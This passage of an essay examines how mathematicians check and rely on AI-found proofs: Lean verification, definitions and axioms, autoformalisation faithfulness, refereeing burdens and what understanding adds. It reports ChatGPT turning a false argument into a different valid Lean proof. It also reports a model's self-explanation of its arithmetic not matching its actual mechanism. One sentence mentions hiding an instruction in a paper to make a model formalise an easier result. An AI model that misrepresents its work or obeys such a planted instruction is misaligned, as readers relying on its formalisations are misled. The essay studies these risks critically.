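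This matters most to people who design new proteins. Some design programs repeatedly alter a sequence to improve AlphaFold's prediction for it, so AlphaFold is the evaluator, as in the searches that evolved circuits and programs. Such a search can find sequences that score well only because AlphaFold is wrong about them, and Feldman and colleagues cite work in which designs with high confidence scores failed in the laboratory. They recommend comparing AlphaFold 3's answer with ESMFold's. A disagreement is a warning, but both systems learned from known structures and could make the same mistake, so designers still have to make the protein and test it.

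## How people check and rely on what they do not understand

Mathematicians often have a check that AlphaFold's users lack. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, points out that several conjectures recently settled with AI came with Lean proofs. But Lean's acceptance of a proof establishes less than many readers assume.

### What a reader has to trust

When Lean accepts a proof, it has checked that a formal statement follows from certain axioms. Anyone who concludes that the theorem in the paper is true also trusts the kernel, the axioms, the definitions and the formal statement.

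Kernels can have bugs. *Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025) reports that in the early 2010s a bug in the kernel of Rocq, then called Coq, briefly let it certify false theorems. The kernel also depends on other software and on a chip, and in 1994 a flaw in Intel's Pentium chip caused errors in some divisions. Users can guard against such faults by running several checkers, written by different programmers, on different machines, as people did with the Riemann proof. Yu and Jia worry that this only replaces trust in one program with trust in others. It does, but a false proof would then have to get past all of them.

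Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on. This matters because users can add their own axioms, and can write `sorry` in place of a proof they haven't found. If one axiom contradicts the others, every statement becomes provable. In 1901 Bertrand Russell showed that the informal rules mathematicians used for sets contradicted each other. Even if today's standard axioms are consistent, nobody can prove it from those axioms alone, so people trust them partly because a century of use has produced no contradiction.

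Definitions are easier to get wrong. A function in Lean has to return a value for every input, so library designers choose a default where no value makes sense. The function `sInf`, for example, returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, but returns 0 if the set is empty. Suppose someone defines n as the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers, counting 0 as a natural number. There is no such n, because every number is itself plus 0. Lean nevertheless sets n to 0 and accepts theorems about 1/(n + 1) as if n existed. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives Lean code that contains this mistake and compiles. A reader can often catch such errors by trying a definition on simple and extreme cases, or by proving familiar facts from it.

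The formal statement may also differ from the theorem people had in mind. In spring 2026 Meta claimed that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who disputed this. Jack McCarthy examined a book in which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements, and could not find one that was formalised accurately. Brian Nugent looked at algebraic geometry and found that the system had proved only what Mathlib already contained. Meta had checked whether the translations preserved the meaning, but mainly with other AI systems.

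The best way so far to audit a formal statement is to have someone who knows the subject read it. The work depends on the number and difficulty of the statements, not the length of the proofs. Anthropic's recent formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, but the theorem is short: aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is above 2. Reading Meta's 45,000 declarations at five minutes each would take about two working years.

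### How a false argument became a correct proof

Bastounis and colleagues are mainly interested in *faithfulness*, which is whether a formal text has the same meaning as the ordinary text it is supposed to translate. A proof can be unfaithful even when the statement is right. They demonstrate this with a cubic polynomial,

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

which is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a false proof of this true statement. It claims that p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that neither factor is negative. Both claims are wrong, because at x = 0 the product is −1 but p(0) is 1, and x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1.

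They gave this argument to ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, and asked for a Lean version. ChatGPT returned a valid proof that uses the correct factors instead:

p(x) = (x + 1)(x − 1)²

For the values in question, neither x + 1 nor a square is ever negative. Someone who knew only that Lean had accepted the "translation" would wrongly conclude that the original argument was sound.

ChatGPT also replaced a correct argument with a different one. The statement was that if A is a symmetric matrix, the diagonal entries of A² never add up to a negative number. The written proof changes coordinates so that A has zeros off the diagonal, then adds the squares of the diagonal entries. ChatGPT's Lean proof skips the change of coordinates and adds the squares of all the original entries. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), the written proof gives 3² + (−1)² = 10 and the Lean proof gives 1 + 4 + 4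 + 1 = 10.

This happens because the AI usually drafts a Lean proof with the written proof as a guide, runs the checker, and revises the draft until the checker accepts it. The checker has the same role as the evaluator in the searches that evolved circuits and programs, and it doesn't compare the Lean proof with the written one. If the written proof is wrong, the system can succeed only by finding a different proof.

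### Where the Navier–Stokes paper and code differ

OpenAI describes its code as "Lean 4 formalizations of the results" in its two papers on fluids. Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the code with the Navier–Stokes paper and found mismatches.

One of them is in an estimate about functions of two variables that repeat in both directions, like wallpaper. Given such a function F with average zero, the task is to find a function G, also with average zero, whose rate of change in one fixed direction is F. The estimate limits how large G and its derivatives can be. In the paper, a bound on the first m + 4 derivatives of F is enough to limit the first m derivatives of G, while the Lean version needs a bound on the first m + 5.

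Both proofs break F into waves and find G by dividing each wave by a number. That number can be as small as a constant times 1/|k|, where |k| measures the wave's frequency, so the division can enlarge the wave by a factor proportional to |k|. In the paper, the four extra derivatives leave terms of size 1/|k|³. The number of waves with a frequency near |k| is roughly proportional to |k|, so the total behaves like 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … and is finite. The Lean proof needs one more derivative because it applies a general lemma that leaves terms of size 1/|k|⁴.

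The estimate in the Lean code is therefore weaker than the paper's. The main theorem still passed Lean's check, so the estimates in the code are strong enough for the proof in the code. But the check does not confirm the paper's stronger estimate. A mathematician who wanted to apply that estimate to a function with only m + 4 derivatives would have to check the written argument herself.

Bastounis and colleagues found a larger difference in a bound on pressure, which the paper uses to show that two flows with the same starting conditions and force must be the same. The Lean bound includes an extra quantity that measures how quickly the velocity varies from place to place, and its proof uses different inequalities. The two bounds are hard to compare. ChatGPT described the mismatch in about three minutes when the researchers directed it to each passage, but they also compared the texts by hand,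 which they call highly time consuming.

They do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. OpenAI's description of the code is compatible with some of what they found, since OpenAI promises formal versions of the *results* rather than a line-by-line translation. The description is less accurate about the two estimates, which are also results in the paper. Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" the proof's correctness. That is reasonable for the main theorem, but the certificate does not cover every step of the 166 pages.

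### What the undecidability theorem covers

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their argument extends the example of the number n that doesn't exist. Suppose a textbook gives a polynomial equation containing n and several unknowns. It defines n as the smallest natural number for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers, then states some simple algebra about 1/(n + 1). Translating this faithfully requires knowing whether such an n exists, because if it doesn't, the algebra is about nothing.

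They show that once there are at least nine unknowns besides n, no algorithm can determine this for every polynomial, even with access to an oracle for the halting problem, a hypothetical device that always correctly determines whether a given computer program eventually stops. They then construct ever harder definitions, without limit, and conclude that faithful autoformalisation is "harder than any computational problem".

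The theorem is about a system that must give the right answer for every possible definition, so it doesn't show that any particular paper is impossible to translate. Authors usually prove that the objects they define exist. When they don't, a translator could add existence as an explicit assumption or report that it can't determine whether the object exists. The theorem also applies to every algorithm, so it doesn't reveal a special weakness of language models. Meta's textbooks are better evidence of what goes wrong in practice.

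### Knowledge from a machine nobody can follow

Duede and Davey argue that a transparent checker lets people gain a priori knowledge, which rests on reasoning rather than experience, from an opaque machine. They imagine a neural network that judges whether configurations in the four-colour proof are reducible, and that nobody has ever caught making a mistake. If it judged all of Appel and Haken's configurations reducible, people would have strong evidence for the theorem, but that evidence would rest only on the network's track record.

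Suppose a machine stores its proof as a long series of small steps. People can write a program that checks these steps just as they would themselves. At any moment they could say what the program is doing, for instance that it is on step 154,835 and is checking that B follows from A and "if A then B". Burge's argument about memory and computers implies that they may then rely on the program as they rely on their own reasoning. If it finds no error, they know that a correct proof exists, and therefore that the theorem is true, even if nobody could ever follow the machine's search or read its proof.

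Lean's kernel fits this description fairly well, at least for people who understand how it works. But they come to know only the formal statement. To know the ordinary theorem, somebody still has to understand the definitions and see that they are the right ones. The argument also requires a proof that people can check, and outsiders did not have one for OpenAI's Yang–Mills result in October.

### Why proofs by language models are harder to check

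Tanswell and Berg are more pessimistic. In *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, they argue that a proof written by a language model is harder to check than one written by a person. A referee often starts with the main idea of a colleague's proof, asks whether the methods suit the problem, and assumes that the author got the routine parts right. Language models can make mistakes anywhere, including in lines that no competent mathematician would get wrong, and they write those lines as fluently as the rest. Better models may make checking harder, because people are bad at staying alert for rare errors.

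The writer Cory Doctorow calls this arrangement, in which the machine does the creative work and a person watches for its mistakes, a "reverse centaur". Tanswell and Berg admit that the evidence about how mathematicians read is mixed, since some eye-tracking studies suggest that they do read line by line. But their argument doesn't depend much on this, because even a referee who reads every line can read a line less carefully when she expects it to be routine.

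They also doubt that autoformalisation solves the problem. A model learns from a finite number of examples, so it may have learned a concept that matches addition in every case so far but differs in the next. If the model misuses a concept while translating a paper, Lean may reject a valid argument or accept a proof of something trivial. A dishonest author could also hide an instruction in the paper for the model to formalise an easier result.

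This is a good reason not to let a model write both the statement and the proof without supervision. The reason is much weaker when people have settled the statement themselves, because if the model then misuses a concept in the proof, either the mistake does no harm or the kernel rejects the proof. The computer scientist Talia Ringer, whom Tanswell and Berg quote, makes nearly the same point. Duede and Davey's argument therefore works well for the Riemann hypothesis, where other people had written the formal statement before the proof existed, but badly for Meta's textbooks, where an AI system wrote the statements too.

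### More proofs than people to check them

There may not be enough people to do the checking. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) predicts a change from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance", in which AI systems produce proofs faster than mathematicians can verify them, explain them, referee them and work them into textbooks. Dozens of AI-generated submissions have already reached sites such as the Erdős problems database. Tao thinks many of them are likely to be correct, but no expert has offered to check and vouch for a substantial number of them. Several of the people who submitted them say they aren't qualified to do so themselves.

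The First Proof project is an independent trial in which experts refereed AI proofs. Mathematicians contribute research problems they have solved but whose solutions have never appeared online. In the second batch, four AI systems attempted ten such problems, using models publicly available on 28 May 2026. Experts judged both the mathematics and the writing. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

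Seven out of ten is impressive, but it counts every problem that any of the four systems passed, so someone who asks only one system may have less than a 70% chance of getting a correct proof. A user with four different answers would still need a referee to tell her which one to trust. Tanswell and Berg note that checking is much easier when the tester knows what answer to expect. The contributors had their own solutions, but with an open problem nobody knows what the answer should be.

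AI formalisation can do much of the line-by-line checking, but a formal proof does not give referees a readable account of the argument. Tao complains that AI systems often dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the new ones. Human authors tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, which help readers see where to slow down. Very polished AI writing can remove those signs.

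Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to solve a problem and more for refereeing and explaining. He also recommends the Leiden Declaration, guidelines from June 2026 endorsed by the International Mathematical Union. Under these guidelines, authors should disclose their use of AI and supply formal proofs where feasible, which would make refereeing easier. His own rule is that authors should not publish a result, even one with a formal proof, unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it.

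By that rule, Alpöge should probably not have published his Riemann proof in November, since he admitted he did not understand all of it. The rule makes sense for journals, which have few referees and help decide who gets credit. It would be too strict for deciding what to believe, because a theorem with a sound formal proof is true whether or not its author can explain it.

### Rules for relying on such a solution

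Kevin Buzzard, whom Tanswell and Berg quote, says of computer proofs that "you can choose your level of paranoia". How much checking is worth the trouble depends on what a mistake would cost. For someone who has to rely on a solution that she doesn't understand, the cases above support these rules:

- Find out exactly which formal statement the checker accepted, and rely on that rather than on the summary in a paper or press release.
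- Read the definitions in the statement, or ask a specialist to do it. Try them on cases with known answers, including zero and the empty set. Definitions that other people wrote before the proof existed are safer.
- Look at the list of axioms, and compare any unusual ones with published theorems. If a lot depends on the result, run a second checker on another machine.
- Treat the rest of the accompanying paper as unchecked. Before reusing one of its lemmas, find the formal version and compare the conditions, because even one extra derivative can matter.
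- If there is only a written proof, look for a named expert who has read it and is willing to vouch for it. The routine steps need as much attention as the difficult ones, and fluent writing is no evidence that they are right.
- If there is no proof to check, find out how often the same system has been right about similar problems, as a careful user of AlphaFold would. Ask for the failures too. Tao warns that people announce successes but not failures, so a list of solved problems reveals little about how often a system is wrong.

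## Whether any of these solutions arose without understanding anywhere

The table below applies the first section's working definition of understanding to the main cases. Each cell shows whether, when the solution first appeared, a party could explain why it worked and, after an arrow, whether people in that role can now. "Method only" means the designers understood their procedure but not the solution it produced. A dash means nobody clearly had the role.

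| Case | Designer | Finder | Checker | User | Community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balmer's formula | – | No | No → yes | No → yes | No → yes |
| Sommerfeld's formula | Partly | Partly | Partly → yes | Partly → yes | Partly → yes |
| Four-colour theorem | Partly | Partly | Partly | Rarely | Partly |
| Finite simple groups | Partly | Each a part | Partly | Rarely | Partly → mostly |
| Chess endgame tables | Method only | No | No | No → a little | No → a little |
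| Pythagorean triples | Method only | No | No | – | No |
| Thompson's circuit | Method only | No | No | – | No → partly |
| 48 multiplications | Method only | Disputed | No | No → partly | No → partly |
| Ramanujan Machine formulas | Method only | No | No | – | No → often |
| Unit distances | Method only | Disputed | Yes | Yes | No → yes |
| Forced Navier–Stokes | Method only | Disputed | No | – | No → partly |
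| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge's November proof) | Method only | Alpöge partly, Claude disputed | No | No | No → partly |
| AlphaFold's shapes | Method only | Disputed | No | No | Partly |

### Three different claims

Someone who says that a solution arose "without understanding" may mean any of these:

- Whoever or whatever found the solution did not understand it.
- Nobody at the time understood the solution.
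- Nobody understood anything relevant to it.

Many of the cases support the claim that the finder did not understand the solution. Balmer could not explain his formula, and nobody thinks that a chess program working backwards from checkmate, or a random change to a circuit, understands anything.

Fewer cases involve a solution that nobody understood at the time. Balmer's formula is one, because physicists could not explain it until 1913. Thompson's circuit is another, and the Pythagorean triples proof still is, because nobody can explain why the limit is 7825. The four-colour theorem and the classification are not examples, because people understood the strategy and many of the parts. Gamburd says that each part of the classification is understood by someone, whereas nobody had yet understood any part of OpenAI's fluid proof from its text. Both claims are too strong, because in 1981 nobody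 had a complete argument for the quasithin case, and the opening pages of OpenAI's paper explain roughly why the flow blows up.

The claim that nobody understood anything relevant is much stronger, and people disagree about what would count as relevant.

### Selection and blind search

The best argument that a solution can arise without understanding anywhere comes from biology. When a new virus infects someone, some of her immune cells multiply with small random changes in the gene for their antibody, and the cells whose antibodies bind to the virus best multiply most. This is the same loop of random variation and selection that produced Thompson's circuit, but without a programmer. People recovered from infections this way for thousands of years before anyone knew antibodies existed.

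If an effective antibody counts as a solution, then a solution can arise without any understanding. One could object that the antibody solves no problem because nobody posed one, but a sick person seems to have a problem even before a biologist describes it.

Blind search could in principle do the same in mathematics. A program could write out every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and have Lean's kernel check each one. If a statement has a formal proof, the program would eventually find it, even if the programmer knew nothing about the subject. But with 100 characters to choose from, there are 10^2000 strings of 1,000 characters, so no computer could get as far as even a short research proof.

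Any search that succeeds in practice must therefore avoid most of the possibilities. Avigad thinks understanding lets mathematicians do this when they face a huge number of possible steps at every point in a proof. If he is right, a system that finds a long proof in a few days probably has some of the abilities that make up understanding.

But other things can also narrow a search. Thompson's run tested only a tiny share of the possible circuits, and it succeeded because a series of small improvements led to a good circuit. Thompson had to choose a score that rewarded small improvements, but he didn't have to know what those improvements would be.

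### What people contributed

One objection to the strongest claim is that in every case in the table, people posed the problem, built the test or developed the theory that the finder used.

The user can contribute very little. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes how, in August, Claude raised the proportion of zeta zeros proven to lie on Riemann's line. An Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis and left every mathematical choice to it. The attempt, three months before Alpöge's proof, did not prove the hypothesis. Claude generated more than 600 initial ideas, coordinated about sixty subagents and wrote about 31 million tokens of mathematics, or roughly 23 million words. Mathematicians then read and condensed the argument. Even here, Riemann had posed the problem, and Claude had learned from texts by people who had worked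 on it since.

Understanding a problem is different from understanding its solution. Francis Guthrie understood the four-colour question in 1852 as well as Appel and Haken did in 1976, but he didn't know why the answer was yes. Someone who understands a problem may still recognise a solution, just as anyone can tell that a key opens a lock without knowing how locks work. If understanding the problem counts as relevant understanding, then no solution to a problem that people have deliberately posed can arise without it, and the strongest claim is false of all these cases, though for a rather uninteresting reason.

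The theory people had already developed is a better reason to reject the claim that these solutions arose without understanding anywhere. In *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, Castelvecchi wrote in May 2026 that AI systems were still mostly reusing techniques from the literature. The unit distance proof, for example, depends on towers of number fields that Golod and Shafarevich understood well, though they didn't know these towers would answer Erdős's question. People understood the parts of the proof before the model found it, but apparently nobody understood how to combine them into a solution.

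The answer depends on what has to be understood. People understood something relevant in every case in the table, but in several, nobody understood why the solution worked. Those cases show that a correct breakthrough doesn't require anyone to understand it at the time.

### When search can replace insight

If insight means finding the decisive step, Thompson's circuit shows that insight doesn't always require understanding. A search can find such a step when a test can score partial progress, or when there are few enough possibilities to try them all.

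A long proof is harder to find because a proof checker can confirm that each step is valid but not whether it leads anywhere useful. If a proof needs 20 choices with ten options each, there are 10^20 possible paths. Someone who can reliably discard eight of the ten options at each choice has only about a million left.

In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) calls the ability to do this a "nose" for progress. He lists eight ways to look for an example with some desired property. Trying well-known examples or choosing one at random should suit a fast machine with broad knowledge. Other ways need more judgement, such as trying to prove that no such example exists, noticing where the attempt fails, and looking there for an example.

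Gowers suspected that language models did not yet have this ability to the same extent as people. When he discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, it often claimed to have reduced the question to a narrower one, and it could do this five times without obvious progress. He pointed out that published proofs leave out the dead ends, so models have few examples of when to abandon an approach. But he thought they might well acquire this judgement soon. In May he had raised his opinion of them in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (2026), after the 5.5 model produced what he considered PhD-level research in about an hour without serious mathematical help from him.

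### Whether the AI systems understood

Some philosophers would deny that an AI system understands its proof, however well it performs. In 1980 John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook. His answers could pass for a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand them. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. Gamburd similarly describes AI as an oracle that understands nothing.

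Critics replied that the man is only part of the system, and that he and the rulebook together might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and would still not understand. This dispute is about whether the symbols mean anything to the system. The working definition requires only certain abilities, and on Avigad's view it doesn't matter whether a brain or a computer provides them. Someone who accepts Searle's argument therefore has no reason to change their mind when a machine passes a harder test.

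The philosopher Marta Halina gave a more mixed answer in 2021 about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. When an animal solves a new problem by working through possible actions in its head, psychologists who study animals often treat this as a sign of insight. Halina argued that AlphaGo does something comparable, because it plays out possible continuations before choosing a move. But it could not apply what it learned to anything other than Go, so in her view it lacked another important part of creative problem solving.

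Her objection applies less well to the model that disproved Erdős's conjecture. OpenAI describes it as a general-purpose model, not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem, in a statement that a reader quotes on Logic Matters' *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs*.

Margaret Boden, who studied creativity and computers, called an idea creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. She distinguished between combining familiar ideas, exploring an established way of thinking, and changing that way of thinking so that previously impossible ideas become possible. The unit distance proof combined familiar theories and explored them further than people had, but it did not obviously change how mathematicians think. Boden accepted that a program could produce ideas that look creative, but she considered whether it would *really* be creative a philosophical question that depends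 partly on disputed views about meaning and consciousness.

Researchers have also looked for signs of understanding inside language models. In 2025 a team at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the total and another determines that the last digit is 5, and combining them gives 95. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, the model's explanation was the school method of adding the digits and carrying the 1. A model's fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence of how it reached an answer, though people also misreport their own reasoning.

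In the same year the philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz argued that a model's inner workings can be evidence of understanding. In the most demanding kind of understanding they describe, a network stops relying on memorised facts and develops a compact mechanism that connects them. For example, small networks trained on clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2, have learned to represent numbers as angles and add them by rotation. Beckmann and Queloz also stressed that a language model often uses several mechanisms side by side, so its understanding may be very different from a person's.

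These examples are much simpler than a research proof, and outsiders can't examine the unreleased models the same way. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* reports Terence Tao's complaint that the way AI models reach their solutions is often opaque, partly because private companies run them. The best evidence about the unit distance model is the recorded reasoning that Arul Shankar read, which suggests that the model had at least some of the abilities in the working definition.

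A more direct test would be to change the problem and see whether the model can adapt its proof. People can adapt AI proofs to other problems. According to Gamburd, Liam Price obtained a solution to another Erdős problem, number 1196, from a model in the spring. Nat Sothanaphan and Jared Lichtman interpreted and rewrote it, and its key idea later led to a cleaner proof of a different conjecture. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that people adapted the technique of another AI proof, apparently the one about unit distances, to disprove a second major conjecture within a week. These cases show that mathematicians understood the ideas, but not whether the models did.

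### Gowers's test

Gowers wrote his post a few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems. He noticed that the most famous AI results were mostly examples or counterexamples, and suspected the reason was that systems with wide knowledge can try many unpromising ideas. His test therefore requires proofs by methods that are new and surprising, seem natural in hindsight, and are hard to find by accident.

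Gowers's standard of comparison is a 2016 proof about cap sets, which FunSearch later worked on. The proof showed that the size of the largest cap set in n dimensions grows no faster than about 2.756^n. The best earlier limit was only slightly below 3^n. Gowers had never thought of trying anything like the method, and other mathematicians quickly found new uses for it.

If a model passed, its success would be hard to explain as a lucky search. But the method might already exist in an obscure paper in its training data, and The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* predicts that people would argue about whether it did. Gowers suggests experimenting with weaker models that have seen less of the literature, or penalising models during training for exploring too many dead ends.

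Failing the test would show less than passing it. A very fast system may never need to search as selectively as a person does, so its proofs might look like the result of trial and error even if it could explain them and use them elsewhere. The test also relies on what seems natural to people, and a system could conceivably understand a proof that no person finds natural.

### Sarnak's AlphaZero Test

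The number theorist Peter Sarnak proposed a different test, which Gamburd describes. Jacob Tsimerman, his former student, had asked him what an AI system would have to do before he took it seriously. Sarnak named his test after AlphaZero, which learned chess from the rules alone. The system would get only a conjecture that Srinivasa Ramanujan made in 1916, and would have to determine whether it is true without outside data or theory.

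The conjecture is easy to state. Multiply out

x(1 − x)²⁴(1 − x²)²⁴(1 − x³)²⁴…

to get x − 24x² + 252x³ − 1472x⁴ + … Ramanujan conjectured that for every prime p, the number in front of x^p is at most 2p^(11/2) in size. For p = 2, that number is −24 and the limit is about 90.5. Pierre Deligne completed a proof in 1974, using decades of work in algebraic geometry that seems to have little to do with this product.

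Sarnak predicts that the prover would fail on this theorem and on most others whose known proofs depend on large theories. He thinks it would answer immediately if it had access to a database of existing mathematics. He expects provers to help mathematicians by extending theories that people have already developed, much as the chess program Stockfish helps players.

If a prover passed, nobody could say it had borrowed its understanding from human texts. Sarnak thinks people would then know that important statements are true without understanding why. That could happen, but a pass wouldn't guarantee it, because the prover might have invented a theory that people could learn, and it might understand that theory itself.

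If a prover failed Sarnak's test, that would show that it depends on human theories, but not that it lacks understanding. Deligne depended on such theories too, and it is very unlikely that any mathematician could prove Ramanujan's conjecture from nothing. Gamburd compares OpenAI's fluid proof to Stockfish rather than AlphaZero, because the agents started from published human work. The unit distance proof also started from such work, so we can't infer from either result how a prover would do on Sarnak's test.

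## What is lost when a result is verified but not understood

If nobody understands a correct result, how much that matters depends on what people use understanding for. A theorem short enough to prove twice is a helpful first example.

### Adding up the odd numbers

The first four odd numbers add up to a perfect square: 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16 = 4². In general, the first n odd numbers add up to n². One proof uses induction, which means proving the first case and then showing that each case leads to the next. For n = 1 the sum is 1, which is 1². If the first n odd numbers add up to n², then the next odd number is 2n + 1, and

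n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)²

so the formula holds for the next case too, and therefore for every n.

The other proof is a picture in which each odd number forms an L-shaped border around a smaller square:

```
4 4 4 4
3 3 3 4
2 2 3 4
1 2 3 4
```

There is one 1, three 2s, five 3s and seven 4s. Enlarging an n × n square takes n entries along the top, n down the side and one in the corner, which makes 2n + 1.

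Induction proves that the first n odd numbers add up to n², but it requires knowing the answer in advance and doesn't show where the square comes from. A picture in which each odd number adds an L-shaped layer to a square lets a reader find the answer and see what would change it. Leaving out the first odd number removes a corner, so 3 + 5 + 7 = 16 − 1. The idea also works for a cube of blocks. Enlarging a cube of side n to side n + 1 takes three faces, three edges and a corner, or 3n² + 3n + 1 blocks, so 1 + 7 + 19 + 37 = 4³.

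The two proofs are more similar than they look, because the induction step is the picture written in algebra. Someone who has seen the picture can recognise it in n² + 2n + 1, but no one needs it to check every line.

### Explanation

The induction most obviously lacks an explanation, but philosophers disagree about what makes a proof explanatory. Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that an explanatory proof depends on a characteristic property of something in the theorem, so that changing the property while keeping the proof's idea gives a new theorem. The picture passes this test, since replacing squares with cubes gave a new theorem. Michael Resnik and David Kushner objected in 1987 that whether a proof explains anything depends on what the reader wants to know.

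Philip Kitcher thought explanation comes from unification, which means deriving many results from a few patterns of argument. Induction is awkward for this view because it is one of the most widely used patterns in mathematics. Kitcher could reply that he discounts patterns so loose that almost anything fits them, but he would then need a standard for deciding which patterns are too loose.

Marc Lange, who gave the calculator example, thinks a proof explains a striking feature of a theorem if it uses a similar feature of the problem. Here the striking feature is that the sum is always a square, and the picture is made of squares. He also argues that induction generally doesn't explain. A proof could instead start from n = 5 and work upwards by adding odd numbers and downwards by subtracting them. If induction explains, then n = 1 helps to explain n = 5 in the usual proof, and n = 5 helps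 to explain n = 1 in the new one. Explanations can't be circular, and Lange sees no reason to prefer either starting point. Alan Baker replied that starting from 1 is more natural, so the usual proof might explain even if the other doesn't.

Steiner and Lange would both prefer the picture, so the loss is real on either account of explanation. But without an agreed account, nobody can say how much explanation a long machine proof lacks. Some truths may also have no short explanation, in which case a machine proof doesn't deprive us of one.

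### Methods, mistakes and new questions

In *Why Do We Prove Theorems?* (1999), Yehuda Rav imagined a machine that could instantly determine whether any mathematical statement is true. He thought the machine would be a disaster for the field, because most mathematical knowledge is in the proofs, not the theorems. One of his examples is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Little depends on whether it is true, but attempts to prove it led to methods that number theorists use on many other problems.

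*The Wandering Must Continue* (Park, 2026) gives a smaller example. Adding the numbers from 1 to 100 one by one gives only the answer, 5,050. Writing them forwards, then backwards underneath, gives a hundred columns that each add up to 101, so the answer is half of 10,100. The same method also proves that the first n odd numbers add up to n². There are n columns that each add up to 2n, so twice the sum is 2n².

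A program that prints a proof gives people more than Rav's machine does, because they can look for methods in the proof. Mathematicians did this within weeks for the unit distance proof. The loss Rav feared can therefore be avoided, but only if people read the proofs.

Understanding also helps people notice and repair errors, as when Appel and Haken replaced faulty configurations. This matters less for formal proofs, since a kernel catches invalid steps and an AI system may be able to fix them. Park is more worried about applications. If a bridge collapses even though the engineers' calculations were valid, somebody has to work out what their model left out. A proof checker can't do that, and neither can a pure mathematician who knows nothing about bridges.

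Knowing what to ask next is harder to replace. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) calls theorems the "residue" of mathematical work and understanding its product. His example is the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when a polynomial map can be reversed. Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in July 2026. Collas compares disproving a conjecture to pruning a branch, because nobody learns from it where to look next. Mathematicians soon began to ask what they could learn from the counterexample about the original statement. Collas thinks the constructive half of mathematics is choosing which definitions are worth making, and that no AI system does this yet, though he wouldn't bet against a future system doing so. Even then, he says, someone would have to recognise a good choice. That is true, but he deliberately leaves open whether a machine could recognise one.

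### Thurston and the training of successors

William Thurston's *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) is the best-known defence of understanding as the aim of mathematics. Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding, rather than how they prove theorems. He wrote that counting theorems is a bit like printing out the first 10,000 primes.

Thurston's best evidence was his own career. As a young man he quickly proved a series of theorems about foliations, which are ways of filling a space with layers like the pages of a book. Within a few years, other mathematicians were leaving the subject, and some told their students to avoid it because he was "cleaning it out". He concluded that his papers were dense and relied on background few readers shared, and that people had wanted understanding more than answers. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much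 more effort into explaining his ideas and helping others develop theirs, and that field grew.

This is one man's account of his own influence, and people can leave a field for other reasons. But the first group of proofs came from someone who understood them and could answer questions. If even those could discourage people, many proofs with no such author could well do more damage.

Bhattacharya worries in *AI is revolutionising mathematics* that if the credit goes to whoever is first, few people will look for a clearer proof of something a machine has already settled. Several people started rewriting the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within days, which suggests otherwise. But that was the most famous problem in mathematics, and an obscure theorem may attract nobody.

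Students also learn from problems they fail to solve. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. (In the letter, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, had warned about AI.) He began with cubes and calculated the differences between successive ones, which are the layers in the block example:

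1, 8, 27, 64, 125 → 7, 19, 37, 61 → 12, 18, 24 → 6, 6

He found that if one lists the nth powers and repeatedly takes the differences between consecutive terms, the result is always n!, the product of the numbers from 1 to n. For cubes that is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. He made no progress on Fermat's theorem but learned a lot. A child could still do this today, since anyone can work on a theorem that has already been proved. But a doctoral student needs a problem that will stay unsolved until she finishes.

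Park estimates that training a research mathematician takes ten to fifteen years, so a country can't quickly replace a generation it failed to train. He fears that administrators will stop paying for human comprehension once machines can produce and check proofs. His example of decline is West Virginia University, which voted in 2023 to end its master's and doctoral programmes in mathematics because of a budget deficit. This shows how easily a university can cut such training, but not that AI causes the cuts.

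The economist Filipe Campante expects AI to make experts more valuable. He and three colleagues asked some readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. These readers then trusted all news less, including the newspaper's own, but they visited its site more often and were more likely to keep their subscriptions. Campante thinks people will similarly want mathematicians who can tell them whether an AI proof is right. The comparison is loose, because formal checkers already do part of that job and newspaper readers have no similar tool. Higher demand for current experts also wouldn't guarantee that anyone trains new ones.

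### From a proof to a textbook

Tao breaks the work of solving a problem into five stages:

1. Someone finds a proof.
2. Someone verifies it.
3. The authors explain it clearly.
4. Other mathematicians digest the result, accept it and use it in their own work.
5. The field incorporates it into its textbooks.

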